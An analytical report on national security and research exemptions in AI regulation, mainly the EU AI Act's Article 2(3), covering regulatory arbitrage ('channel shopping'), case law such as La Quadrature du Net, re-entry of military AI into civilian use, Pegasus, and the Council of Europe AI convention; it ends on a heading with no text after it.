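# National security exemptions in AI regulation and the choice of the least-scrutinised legal channel

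## What national security exemptions are, and why the choice of legal channel matters

A national security exemption is a provision that excludes military, intelligence or security work from a law that would otherwise cover it. Lawyers call any such exclusion a carve-out. Most broad laws and policies on artificial intelligence contain a national security exemption. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and US federal policy puts "national security systems", a legal category of government computer systems, under separate rules. AI laws often exempt scientific research too.

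An activity covered by a national security exemption is usually still subject to other laws. Soldiers answer to the law of armed conflict, and intelligence services answer to their own statutes and, in some countries, to a committee of the legislature. The exemption moves the activity into a different legal channel, meaning a set of rules, authorities and overseers under which someone can lawfully carry it out. Channels differ in how much outsiders can see and stop, so anyone who can choose between them has a reason to care which one applies.

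A data-analysis tool might join phone, travel and payment records and flag people whose patterns look unusual. Its maker could sell the same code to a police force, an army or a company, but the legal requirements would differ. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists law enforcement among the areas in which the EU Act can class a system as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks and the quality of its data, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and register it in an EU database. The same duties could apply if a company used the tool to manage its staff, but very few would apply if it used the tool to spot late deliveries. The Act would not cover an army that used the tool only for military purposes.

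Now suppose the police want the tool without the paperwork. The interior ministry has the domestic intelligence service buy it, and the service passes the flagged names to detectives. The analysis and the people affected are the same, but a different body oversees the tool's use, or none does. Whether this avoids the requirements of a given law depends on the law's wording. The temptation exists wherever a dual-use system, meaning one that serves both civilian and military or security purposes, is subject to two sets of rules.

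### Channel shopping and its relatives

In this report, "channel shopping" means choosing or reshaping a legal channel because it brings less scrutiny, rather than because it fits the activity better. This is a working definition, since the term is not settled.

The phrase echoes forum shopping, which Mead, in *Executive Branch Forum Shopping*, describes as a litigant's choice of a court for its friendlier judges or precedents rather than for convenience. Most people associate the practice with plaintiffs, but Mead writes about government agencies that change how they act to steer which court can review them. His starkest example is from 2025. The US Supreme Court had ruled that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime statute of 1798, must bring their challenges in the district where the government is holding them. A court in the Southern District of Texas then temporarily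 protected everyone detained there. The Department of Homeland Security moved the people it planned to remove into the Northern District, where the court declined to give the same protection. A late-night order from the Supreme Court halted the removals. Legislatures do something similar openly. Stein (2025), in *Administrative Forum Shopping*, points to statutes by which Congress favours one side by stripping courts of jurisdiction or channelling a whole class of cases into one court.

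Regulatory arbitrage, a term from finance and tax, is a more closely related idea. Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) set out a general theory of it. He defines it, as quoted in Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that would be cheapest to govern as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business.

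Bermuda is a case of jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws. Pollman separates this from categorical arbitrage, where the actor stays in the same jurisdiction but arranges its conduct to fall under one law instead of another. One of her examples is Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a broadcast station to reclassify itself and pay lower music royalties. Security exemptions mostly create opportunities for the categorical kind. A software firm that took on a token defence contract in the hope of getting its whole product classed as defence would be trying much the same thing as Pandora.

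These ideas can be stretched too far. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what regulatory arbitrage covers, and warns that using the term for every kind of legal avoidance feeds a belief that all regulation is futile. The term "channel shopping" could have the same problem if it came to mean any use of an exemption. An important difference from finance is that the state is usually the opponent of a bank engaged in arbitrage, whereas a security agency that does the same belongs to the executive that decides what counts as national security.

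### When routing pays

Fleischer's account of the incentive is short: restructuring is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. A simple model carries this over to AI. Every channel has a cost with three parts:

- C, compliance: testing, documentation, staff, audits.
- D, delay: what it costs to wait for an assessment or an approval.
- E, expected sanctions and exposure: the likely cost of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, after allowing for the chance that none of them happens.

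Entering an exempt channel adds a qualifying cost, Q. This is what an actor must spend or give up to get in, such as building a separate version or losing civilian customers. Routing an activity through the exempt channel pays when

(C + D + E in the ordinary channel) − (C + D + E in the exempt channel) > Q.

With invented numbers, let the ordinary channel cost 10 and the exempt one 3, so that the saving is 7.

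| | Ordinary channel | Exempt channel, Q = 4 | Exempt channel, Q = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + D + E | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Qualifying cost | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 11 |

At a Q of 4, the actor gains 3 by moving. At a Q of 8, it would lose 1, so it stays where it is. A rule-maker can also discourage the move without changing Q, by applying a minimum set of duties in every channel. If those duties raised the burden of the exempt channel from 3 to 7, the saving would shrink to 3, and moving would no longer be worthwhile even at a Q of 4. Making the ordinary channel faster or simpler also works, though rule-makers seem to try this last.

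Q is hard to estimate in practice, but for AI it may be small. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report an argument that AI compliance is divisible. Training the model is the expensive part, and once that is done the developer can ship the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. The argument is about selling into several countries, but it applies just as well to legal channels. The paper also reports the opposing view, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models act on the model itself, which makes a separate version for each market costly. If that is right, duties that attach to the model are harder to avoid by switching channels than duties that attach to the paperwork.

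Q can also be a one-off. A firm that pays 8 to set up a cleared defence subsidiary loses money on its first product but is ahead after the second, because the two products together save 14. For a public body that already has both a policing and an intelligence mandate, such as the FBI, Q may be little more than the decision to open a file under one mandate rather than the other.

E depends on who can see the arbitrage. Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. Pollman adds public tolerance, with Uber as her main case. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. Among other failings, it cited a software tool that parts of the company had used elsewhere to evade enforcement by showing investigators a fake version of the app. Uber won a shorter licence in 2018 after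 it agreed to changes that included an independent board for its British operations. Pollman points out that this kind of pressure works only when the public can see the arbitrage. The public can't see it in a classified programme, so a large part of E is missing where the formal duties are also lightest.

The model leaves out revenue. A firm may sell to the army because the army pays well, in which case the firm benefits from the lighter rules but didn't choose the army because of them.

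### Telling shopping from specialisation

The outcome doesn't show why an actor chose a particular channel, and many such choices are innocent. Mead accepts that some forum choice is unavoidable and even useful, because without it everyone with a grievance against the federal government would have to sue in Washington. Four questions help to identify which choices are innocent.

1. Did the activity change, or only its label? An army that retrains the data-analysis tool on battlefield sensor data and uses it to find minefields is doing something new. An intelligence service that runs the police version on the same residents is not.
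2. Did the move follow a new rule? A transfer soon after a law or a court ruling tightened the old channel is suspicious. This is weak evidence taken alone, because new rules also prompt organisations to fix filing errors they should have fixed years before.
3. Who decided? It counts against the move if the body that would otherwise face the scrutiny made the choice alone. It counts in its favour if a court, a legislature or an independent regulator approved it.
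4. Is there an equivalent overseer on the other side? The new overseer need not be the same kind of body. It does need access to the facts and some power to act on them.

The Texas transfers fail on all four questions. The detention itself did not change, the transfers came after a ruling and a protective order, the department being sued chose the destination, and the court there had declined to intervene. Most cases will be less clear-cut. I expect the fourth question to matter most to someone designing a rule, because if switching channels doesn't reduce oversight, an actor has little to gain from it, whatever its motives.

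### Why states exempt security work, and what critics answer

One argument for exemptions is secrecy. The targets of a surveillance tool can learn what to avoid from its entry in a public register. Cheverton notes that a register could easily omit models made for defence and still do damage, because a hostile reader could study the entries for the commercial or open-source models on which defence systems are built. Another argument is speed, since an army whose opponent changes tactics every few weeks cannot wait months for an assessment, and people may die because of the delay.

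Sovereignty is another reason for the exemptions. In the EU this is partly a matter of legal power, since Cheverton writes that the AI Act could never apply directly to military uses because the Union has no authority over them. Military uses also have their own specialised law. The law of armed conflict requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians and prohibits those expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Product-safety law is instead concerned with whether a device might injure its user or a bystander. A weapon that works as intended would fail that test, so the result would not be useful.

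These reasons strongly support exempting particular uses, but they give much less support to exempting everything a given institution does. The argument from specialised law covers only operations. It does not justify exempting software that sorts applications for clerical jobs at a defence ministry, and secrecy is only a weak reason to do so. Cheverton herself says that outside operations, civil law on contracts, crime and liability may still apply to the armed forces.

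Critics reply that the language of security is now used beyond these cases to avoid regulation in general. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, usually against China. In the US, such arguments have been used against regulation of civilian products. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law.

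Abiri takes the belief on its own terms and tests the three promises he finds in it:

- Deregulation buys a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too fast, and cites a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- Deregulation speeds up innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. This is his weaker ground, since much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges.
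- Deregulation makes a country safer. He argues the reverse: fewer safeguards mean easier disinformation and cyberattacks soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and in the long run AI systems that nobody controls.

Abiri's quotations establish that officials and companies use the security argument against ordinary regulation. They do not establish that the speakers disbelieve it, and an argument can be both convenient and true. His case bears on where the boundary of an exemption lies. Even if he is right throughout, that is no reason to deny an exemption to a missile-guidance system. An exemption is limited as long as "national security" describes a use, but once the phrase describes a whole industry, nothing in that industry is left to the ordinary legal channel.

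There is evidence from outside AI that the boundary of national security moves. Eichensehr and Hwang (2023), in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, studied government review of foreign investment and found the US executive making ever broader claims about what national security includes. They suggest that judges, who have long deferred to the executive on national security, may stop doing so. Defenders of exemptions should worry about this too, because narrow claims depend on the same deference.

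Security bodies may also get less from an exemption than they expect. Cheverton's main finding is that the boundaries of carve-outs are "porous" when the technology is dual-use, because civil rules affect defence through its suppliers. If an army buys a product built on a commercial general-purpose model, it also gets any changes made to that model to meet civil rules. Limits on police use can shrink the market for surveillance tools and raise the price for intelligence services. Military customers may also pay part of their suppliers' compliance costs. Cheverton, who spent fifteen years in Britain's Ministry of Defence and whose paper was sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, treats these effects mainly as a problem and urges the defence community to press its views while governments write civil rules. Someone who wants more oversight could welcome the same effects, since duties on the supplier's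 model already set some minimum standards for the exempt channel. But Cheverton's advice also implies that defence interests will try to influence the rules for everyone else even when they have a carve-out.

### What the public record leaves out

Much of this is hard to test, because many of the instruments that govern security uses of AI are unpublished. Schwab and colleagues faced this problem when they mapped rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched the official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and regulators' guidance, and an outside expert had reviewed the results and found nothing further. Even then, they treat the entry as the outcome of a set procedure and do not claim that no such rule exists.

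The study excludes defence and national security because researchers using public sources cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Exemptions for these fields recur across the sample, and the rules that replace the ordinary ones are often secret. The study's counts therefore describe civilian governance only.

An empty record does not prove that an army's AI is ungoverned, but outsiders have to take an official's word that strict internal rules exist. They also usually cannot estimate the cost of the exempt channel, which is the 3 in the table above. Successful shopping is hard to detect because a tool that goes through the exempt channel never appears in the register where a researcher would look for it. The better evidence comes from fields that left records, such as US covert action, where later inquiries opened some of the files, and banking, where regular filings have let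 economists measure arbitrage directly.

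## How the EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, and Recital 24 explains the exclusion. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. When an AI system falls under the exclusion, its maker and user are exempt from the duties on high-risk systems and from the Act's outright bans, including the ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places.

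The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* records that the European Commission first proposed to exclude only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then added national security. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the one containing this exclusion.

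### The three subparagraphs

Under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union already set this limit by providing that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The limit protects national governments but not the EU's own agencies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) place the activities of Europol, the EU police agency, and Frontex, the border agency, within the Act's scope.

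The second subparagraph contains the main exclusion, which covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These are three separate acts. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply of a system in the EU, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, including when an agency builds one for itself. Use means anything done with the system afterwards.

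The phrase "where and in so far" allows one part of a system's life to be exempt and another not, while "exclusively" rules out any other purpose. The two can be reconciled if exclusivity applies to each act separately. On this reading, offering one product to both armies and police forces has two purposes, so the Act applies to that offer. If an army then uses its copy on the battlefield, that use is a separate act with only a military purpose and is exempt.

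The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that runs surveillance for an intelligence service can benefit from it, and a defence ministry doesn't qualify merely because it is a defence ministry. The European Commission reads the exclusion as depending on purposes and uses, not on the body that carries out the activity. The Act doesn't define military, defence or national security purposes. ECNL asked whether, under the draft, facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission served a "military purpose", and the final text doesn't settle the question. A ministry could also argue that software for sorting job applications serves a defence purpose because armies need staff.

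The third subparagraph excludes systems that never enter the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally covers foreign providers and users when a system's output is used in the Union. Without the exclusion, it would cover an American contractor that ran a targeting model on servers in Virginia and sent the results to a European army. If the army forwarded the results to the police for a criminal investigation, the exclusion would no longer apply, but an EU regulator would have trouble finding out because the system is outside the EU.

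Recital 24 gives different reasons for excluding military and defence uses and for excluding national security uses. For military and defence uses, the drafters considered public international law the more suitable framework, especially for lethal force, and also cited the special treaty rules on defence policy. For national security, they cited the member states' sole responsibility for it, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it. The national security justification depends on the quality of those national rules, but Article 2(3) does not require a state to have any that deal with AI.

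### Applying the exclusive-purpose test

The provisions combine into a test of five steps:

1. Establish whether the object is an AI system. General-purpose models raise a separate problem.
2. Pick out the act in question: placing on the market, putting into service, use, or use in the Union of output from elsewhere.
3. List every purpose of that act, going by the provider's documents and marketing and by what the user actually does.
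4. Check that all of those purposes are military, defence or national security purposes. One other purpose brings the act under the Act's rules.
5. Repeat the exercise for each new use, however short.

The tool that joins phone, travel and payment records to flag unusual people can serve for four cases.

| Case | Supply of the system | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Built only for an army | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
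| The army's copy, lent to police for a week | Outside the Act | Police use inside, army use outside |
| Offered to both armies and police forces | Inside the Act | Police use inside, army use outside |
| Civilian product, later used by an intelligence service | Inside the Act | Intelligence use outside, civilian use inside |

An army-only system is an easy case for exclusion if the army really is its only customer, but a label does not prove that it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a disclaimer as insufficient when a provider's terms of service prohibit high-risk uses that its marketing promotes. The draft concerns high-risk classification, not Article 2(3), but the same reasoning would defeat a "defence use only" notice on a product that the provider also markets to police.

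A military AI system lent to a police force falls under the Act, even if the loan is brief or made in an emergency. Under Recital 24, a system enters the Act's scope when someone uses it for other purposes "temporarily or permanently", and that user must ensure compliance. The Commission's guidelines add that the user must verify this before using the system. The police force may also take on the duties of a provider, because Article 25(1) imposes them on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. But that article applies to systems already on the market or in service, and neither the recital nor the guidelines settle whether supplying a system under the military exemption counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service.

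For now, the answer makes less practical difference than the text suggests, because the 2026 amending regulation postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to listed uses such as policing from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A police force that borrowed the army's tool today would have to respect the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, but would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

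In the third case, the maker must comply fully with the Act. The Commission's example is a company that offers biometric identification for both law enforcement and national security, which makes it the provider of a dual-use system. Recital 24 still allows military customers to use the system for exempt purposes, so they get a product built to civilian standards without answering to civilian regulators.

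The recital is loosely drafted on the fourth case. Its last sentence places a civilian system used for national security outside the Act, without limiting the exclusion to that use. Read literally, this means a company could exempt its whole civilian product by finding one intelligence customer. The words "in so far" in the article rule this out, and the Commission describes only "such use" as excluded in its example of an intelligence agency using live facial recognition. The maker therefore still has its duties on the civilian product.

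The case is harder when police ask an intelligence service to run the tool and pass on the flagged names. The Act defines law enforcement to include work that others do on behalf of the police, so whether the exclusion applies would depend largely on who asked for the search and when. If the service runs the search for the detectives, the use has a policing purpose and the exclusion does not apply. If the service finds a name during its own counter-terrorism work and shares it later, the search may well have served only national security at the time. The detectives then receive a list of names rather than an AI system, and the text gives little basis for applying the Act to them.

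Article 2(3) also does not require anyone claiming the exclusion to apply for it, notify a regulator or record their reasons, so a mistaken or dishonest claim will be discovered only if someone else learns of the system.

### General-purpose models

The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks, from the AI systems that developers build on top of them. Article 2(1) mentions the two separately. Recital 97 explains that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and the European Commission repeats this explanation in its answers to common questions about the Act.

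The second and third subparagraphs of Article 2(3) exclude "AI systems" and do not mention models. The omission looks deliberate, because the Act's two research exclusions name "AI systems or AI models". On the ordinary reading, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must therefore meet the Act's duties for such models, even if some of its customers are armies.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules for model providers supports the same reading but does not settle the question. It describes exemptions for open-source models but none for defence or national security. The basic duties are to keep technical documentation, inform developers who build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure them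 against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

These duties stay with the original provider when a defence contractor adapts the model. According to the Commission, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Most military adaptations of a commercial model would fall far below that threshold. The result is usually an exempt system built on a regulated model, which gives a legal basis to Cheverton's observation that civil rules reach defence through its suppliers.

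The Act's rules on models could apply to a model that a state trains for its own intelligence service. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include some internal use, for instance where it affects the rights of people in the Union, as surveillance plainly does. The service would reply that the first subparagraph of Article 2(3) protects national security powers from the whole regulation, including its rules on models. That argument seems strong for a model that only the service uses, but it would do little to exempt a company that sold the same model to the public, because regulating a commercial product does not take away a state's power to protect itself.

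### The dispute over *La Quadrature du Net*

Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion contradicts the case law of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. She relies mainly on *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 judgment on French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to retain data about their customers' communications. The governments argued that the laws concerned national security and therefore fell outside EU law, but the Court held that EU law applied. As Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment, the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, so a state can rely on it when intercepting messages with its own equipment but not when ordering a company to store data.

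Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, since it excludes private companies along with public bodies. Vogiatzoglou notes that governments had already tried in 2021 to add almost the same wording to a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. She regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, and concludes that the exclusion "arguably" conflicts with it.

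One could reply that a legislature may decide how far its own law extends, and parts of the judgment support this. In that 2020 case, the Court of Justice of the EU was interpreting Directive 2002/58, on privacy in electronic communications. It contrasted this with the older Directive 95/46, which excluded security-related data processing "regardless of the person carrying out those operations". The Court had ruled in 2006 that airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for counter-terrorism fell outside the older directive, even though the airlines were private businesses. In 2020 it explained that the two directives differed in scope because their wording differed, and it did not overrule the earlier decision.

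The wording of the AI Act is much closer to the older directive, so the reply is the better argument on whether Article 2(3) is valid. To defeat it, Vogiatzoglou would need a rule in the treaties or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that obliges the Union to regulate security uses of AI, and a judgment about the scope of one directive does not provide one. The facts also differ, because the telecommunications companies acted under legal orders, whereas an AI supplier usually sells by choice. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, a scholarly article on the 2020 rulings, finds their application especially uncertain where private parties other than telecommunications providers are involved.

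The case law still limits what governments can do with the exclusion. The Court held in the same judgment that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by adopting a measure in the name of national security. If a government relabelled ordinary policing as national security, a court could reject the label without questioning the validity of Article 2(3). Vogiatzoglou also cites the Court's long-standing rule that security exceptions must be interpreted strictly. Litigation over what counts as "national security" or "exclusively" is therefore more promising than trying to have the paragraph struck down. Groussot and Petursson (2024) describe a continuing battle between national courts and the Court of Justice over who has the last word on these concepts.

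Vogiatzoglou makes a stronger case about the laws that still apply when the AI Act does not. The EU's data protection laws also exclude national security, but the Court's distinction between state and private activity still applies to those exclusions. If an intelligence service's tool uses phone and payment records that companies first collected, she argues, data protection law and the Charter still apply even if the tool is outside the AI Act. Neither would apply to a system that uses no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU.

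### Telling national security from public security before a sale

The exclusion covers national security but not public security, which the Act places within law enforcement. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. In other judgments, the Court has excluded road safety and the organisation of the courts from national security.

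The definition of public security is very similar to that of national security. Vogiatzoglou quotes an EU regulation under which public security presupposes a serious threat to "one of the fundamental interests of society", such as a threat to institutions or to the survival of the population. Terrorism and cyberattacks, which EU law already regulates, can belong to either category.

The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the nature, seriousness and particular circumstances of the threat. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, a national security threat is severe and is present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. This distinction was workable in the case before the Court, which concerned when a government could order companies to retain everyone's data, because a judge reviewing such an order can examine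 the evidence of a threat at the time and check that the order has an end date.

The European Commission's draft on high-risk systems requires the provider to assess a system's intended use before placing it on the market. At that stage, the provider has no evidence about the seriousness of the threat, which determines the legal category and depends on the investigation rather than the software. The same network-analysis tool might help to find a bomb-maker in one investigation and a drug dealer in the next. ECNL argued during the negotiations that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for a bomb threat, and that nobody can define an exclusively national security technology in advance.

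The final text meets part of that objection, because the test still applies after the sale. A supplier that honestly expected only intelligence customers does not secure a permanent exemption for every later use. But someone has to notice the change of use, and according to Vogiatzoglou, increasing collaboration between agencies blurs the line between law enforcement and national security at the institutional level as well as in the definitions. In a joint counter-terrorism centre, police officers and intelligence staff may use the same system. A provider that knows its product is going there would be wise to treat it as dual-use.

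### Re-entry into civilian use

Re-entry occurs when a system moves from an exempt use to one that the ordinary law covers. The Act applies from then on, but it does not apply retroactively to the months in which the developer chose the data and trained the system. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports an objection from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi that by the time a system reaches the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed.

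The records matter because the high-risk duties on data quality and risk management relate to development. A developer working under the exclusion may have used classified data, or war-zone data that poorly represents the people of a European city. Testing the finished system can reveal some of the resulting errors, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what was in the training set, particularly for rare cases that the test misses.

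The duty also falls on the wrong party, at least in practice. Recital 24 puts it on the entity that makes the new use, such as a police force or a hospital, which may have no contract with the original developer and no security clearance to read its files. To comply, the entity will have to rebuild the evidence or give up the system, and if it does neither, it can blame the missing documents on the product's military origin.

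Besliu looks for the risk in the European Defence Fund, through which the EU finances military research. One project, FaRADAI, received €18 million and involves several companies, including HENSOLDT, which works on AI for military settings where data are scarce. The Spanish company Indra leads another project, EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also develop dual-use AI. Indra aims IndraMind at defence operations and civil infrastructure, and HENSOLDT has developed mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft.

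This shows that re-entry is possible, but not that it has happened. HENSOLDT told Besliu that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. Besliu finds that no EU institution has the authority to track the fund's AI systems after a project ends, and a Commission spokesperson described the fund as a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that".

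Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI is ungoverned. He told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet "de facto mandatory" standards for procurement, certification and operation. Armies have strong reasons to reject equipment that fails, and a certified system may come with more paperwork than many civilian products. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX remained sceptical because a military system that keeps changing would need continuing checks against civilian requirements.

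Much depends on what the defence standards require. A test of whether software recognises enemy vehicles in fog helps a buyer judge its reliability, but it doesn't show whether the same software, slightly retrained, would flag innocent members of one ethnic group more often than others. Gambula's reply weakens the claim that documentation never exists, but it does not show that the documents cover civilian harms or that a civilian regulator could read them. He also thinks constitutional limits prevent the EU from adopting centralised oversight like that of the US Department of Defense, so he points to shared European defence standards, which national authorities can choose to adopt.

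### Whether a separate exempt version pays

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will use the exclusion to avoid the Act. A developer that supplies both police forces and intelligence services would need at least two types of system, one compliant and one not. Commercial providers typically develop useful AI before security agencies adopt it, so a compliant version often already exists. She considers the Act's requirements fairly basic, and law enforcement has several exceptions from them. An exempt version would therefore save little, and she concludes that investing in one "might simply not prove profitable".

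Her argument is plausible for a firm that sells one product to many kinds of customer. In the cost model, such a firm faces a high qualifying cost and a small saving. But she gives no figures, and the second version would cost almost nothing if only its documents differed, as in the argument that Schwab and colleagues report. Her argument also doesn't apply to a supplier that sells only to intelligence services, because it has no civilian market to lose.

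The exclusion's larger weakness concerns the practices that the Act bans. A developer of a prohibited form of live facial recognition can't sell it to police by complying with the Act, so the exclusion is worth the product's entire value to the developer, not just the saved paperwork. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), an article by ECNL, raised this concern when it warned that companies and governments could "recycle" prohibited systems for national security.

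### How governments invoked national security over Pegasus

Broad claims of national security have already limited outside scrutiny in Europe. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to a phone's messages, microphone and location. The European Parliament opened an inquiry in 2022, after researchers and journalists had reported the use of Pegasus against politicians, lawyers and reporters in several member states. The committee could question governments but could not make them open their intelligence files, and several governments answered that national security was solely their responsibility.

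Hungarian law lets the justice minister authorise surveillance for national security purposes, whereas an ordinary criminal investigation would need a judge's approval. In Spain, judges had approved the surveillance of 18 people linked to the Catalan independence movement, but the head of the intelligence service confirmed this only to a closed parliamentary committee. In both countries, outsiders had little means of testing whether the threat justified the surveillance.

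In June 2023 the Parliament called for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. The member states still had none when Vogiatzoglou wrote at the end of 2024. She sees Pegasus as a bad precedent for the AI Act because the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exclusion until a case reaches the Court of Justice, and their approaches may differ widely.

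ECNL draws a narrower lesson from Pegasus, which was nominally a tool for national security alone but which agencies also used for what they called law enforcement. Under Article 2(3), an AI system with that history would lose its exemption for the policing use. The written rule is therefore better than the one ECNL feared. But the Pegasus affair gives no reason to think that a government would volunteer the facts needed to apply it, and years of press reports and a parliamentary inquiry did not bring them out.

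### The Council of Europe's looser wording

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets states choose not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

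"Related to" is a much easier condition to meet than "exclusively for". A database shared between counter-terrorism and ordinary policing would fall under the AI Act because of its ordinary policing use. Under the convention, a government could argue that the whole activity relates to national security. The convention also has no equivalent of the AI Act's rule for a system that an army lends to the police.

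Unlike Article 2(3), the AI convention attaches a condition to its exemption. Vogiatzoglou still finds the exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, does not exclude national security from its scope. The AI convention's explanatory report lists that treaty among the obligations that continue to bind states. The condition therefore adds no new duty, but it makes it harder for a government to present the exemption as permission to ignore existing ones. A person wrongly singled out by an exempt AI system can still bring a human rights claim against the state, but only if they learn that the system exists.

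## Research, policing and migration exceptions in the EU AI Act

An organisation that can't use the military and security exclusion in Article 2(3) may still avoid part of the AI Act. Two research exclusions take work outside the Act altogether, though one applies only until the system is released. The Act does cover police, border and asylum authorities, but it gives them permissions that other users lack, a register closed to the public and, for some systems, longer deadlines.

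| Provision | What falls away | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3), security | The whole Act | Other law |
| Article 2(6), scientific research | The whole Act, while research is the only purpose | Other law |
| Article 2(8), work before release | The whole Act, until release | Other law, and the Act's rules on real-world testing |
| Article 5 exceptions, live facial recognition | The ban | Authorisation, an impact assessment, notice to regulators |
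| Article 46, emergencies | Conformity assessment before first use | The technical requirements, and authorisation, sometimes afterwards |
| Article 49(4), registration | The public entry | A shorter entry that regulators can read |
| Article 111, older systems | The high-risk duties, in most cases until a later date | The bans |

### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, a university's protein-folding model can stay outside the Act for years, even if the laboratory uses it every day.

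Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion depends on the stage of the work, so a company building recruitment software benefits from it until release, even though its purpose was commercial from the first day.

Both research exclusions have limits. Under Recital 25, an ordinary AI product does not become exempt because a scientist uses it for research. Article 2(8) requires developers to obey other EU law, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The exclusion therefore covers a developer that uses old case files to train a tool for flagging unusual people, but not one that runs the tool on a city's live travel records for a month to see whether the flags are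 useful.

Article 60 then applies to high-risk systems. The developer must submit a testing plan to the national regulator and normally needs the informed consent of the people it tests the system on. Police can test without consent where asking for it would prevent the test, provided the test has no negative effect on those people and the police delete their data afterwards. The 2026 amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended these testing rules beyond listed uses such as policing and recruitment to AI in many regulated products.

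The words "sole purpose" are harder to apply in a company that does research and sells the results. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the lines between laboratory and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, are often blurred, which leaves room for misuse. A later sale would end the exemption, but by then the developer would already have made its choices about data and training, as when a military system enters civilian use.

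### Agents that left the test environment

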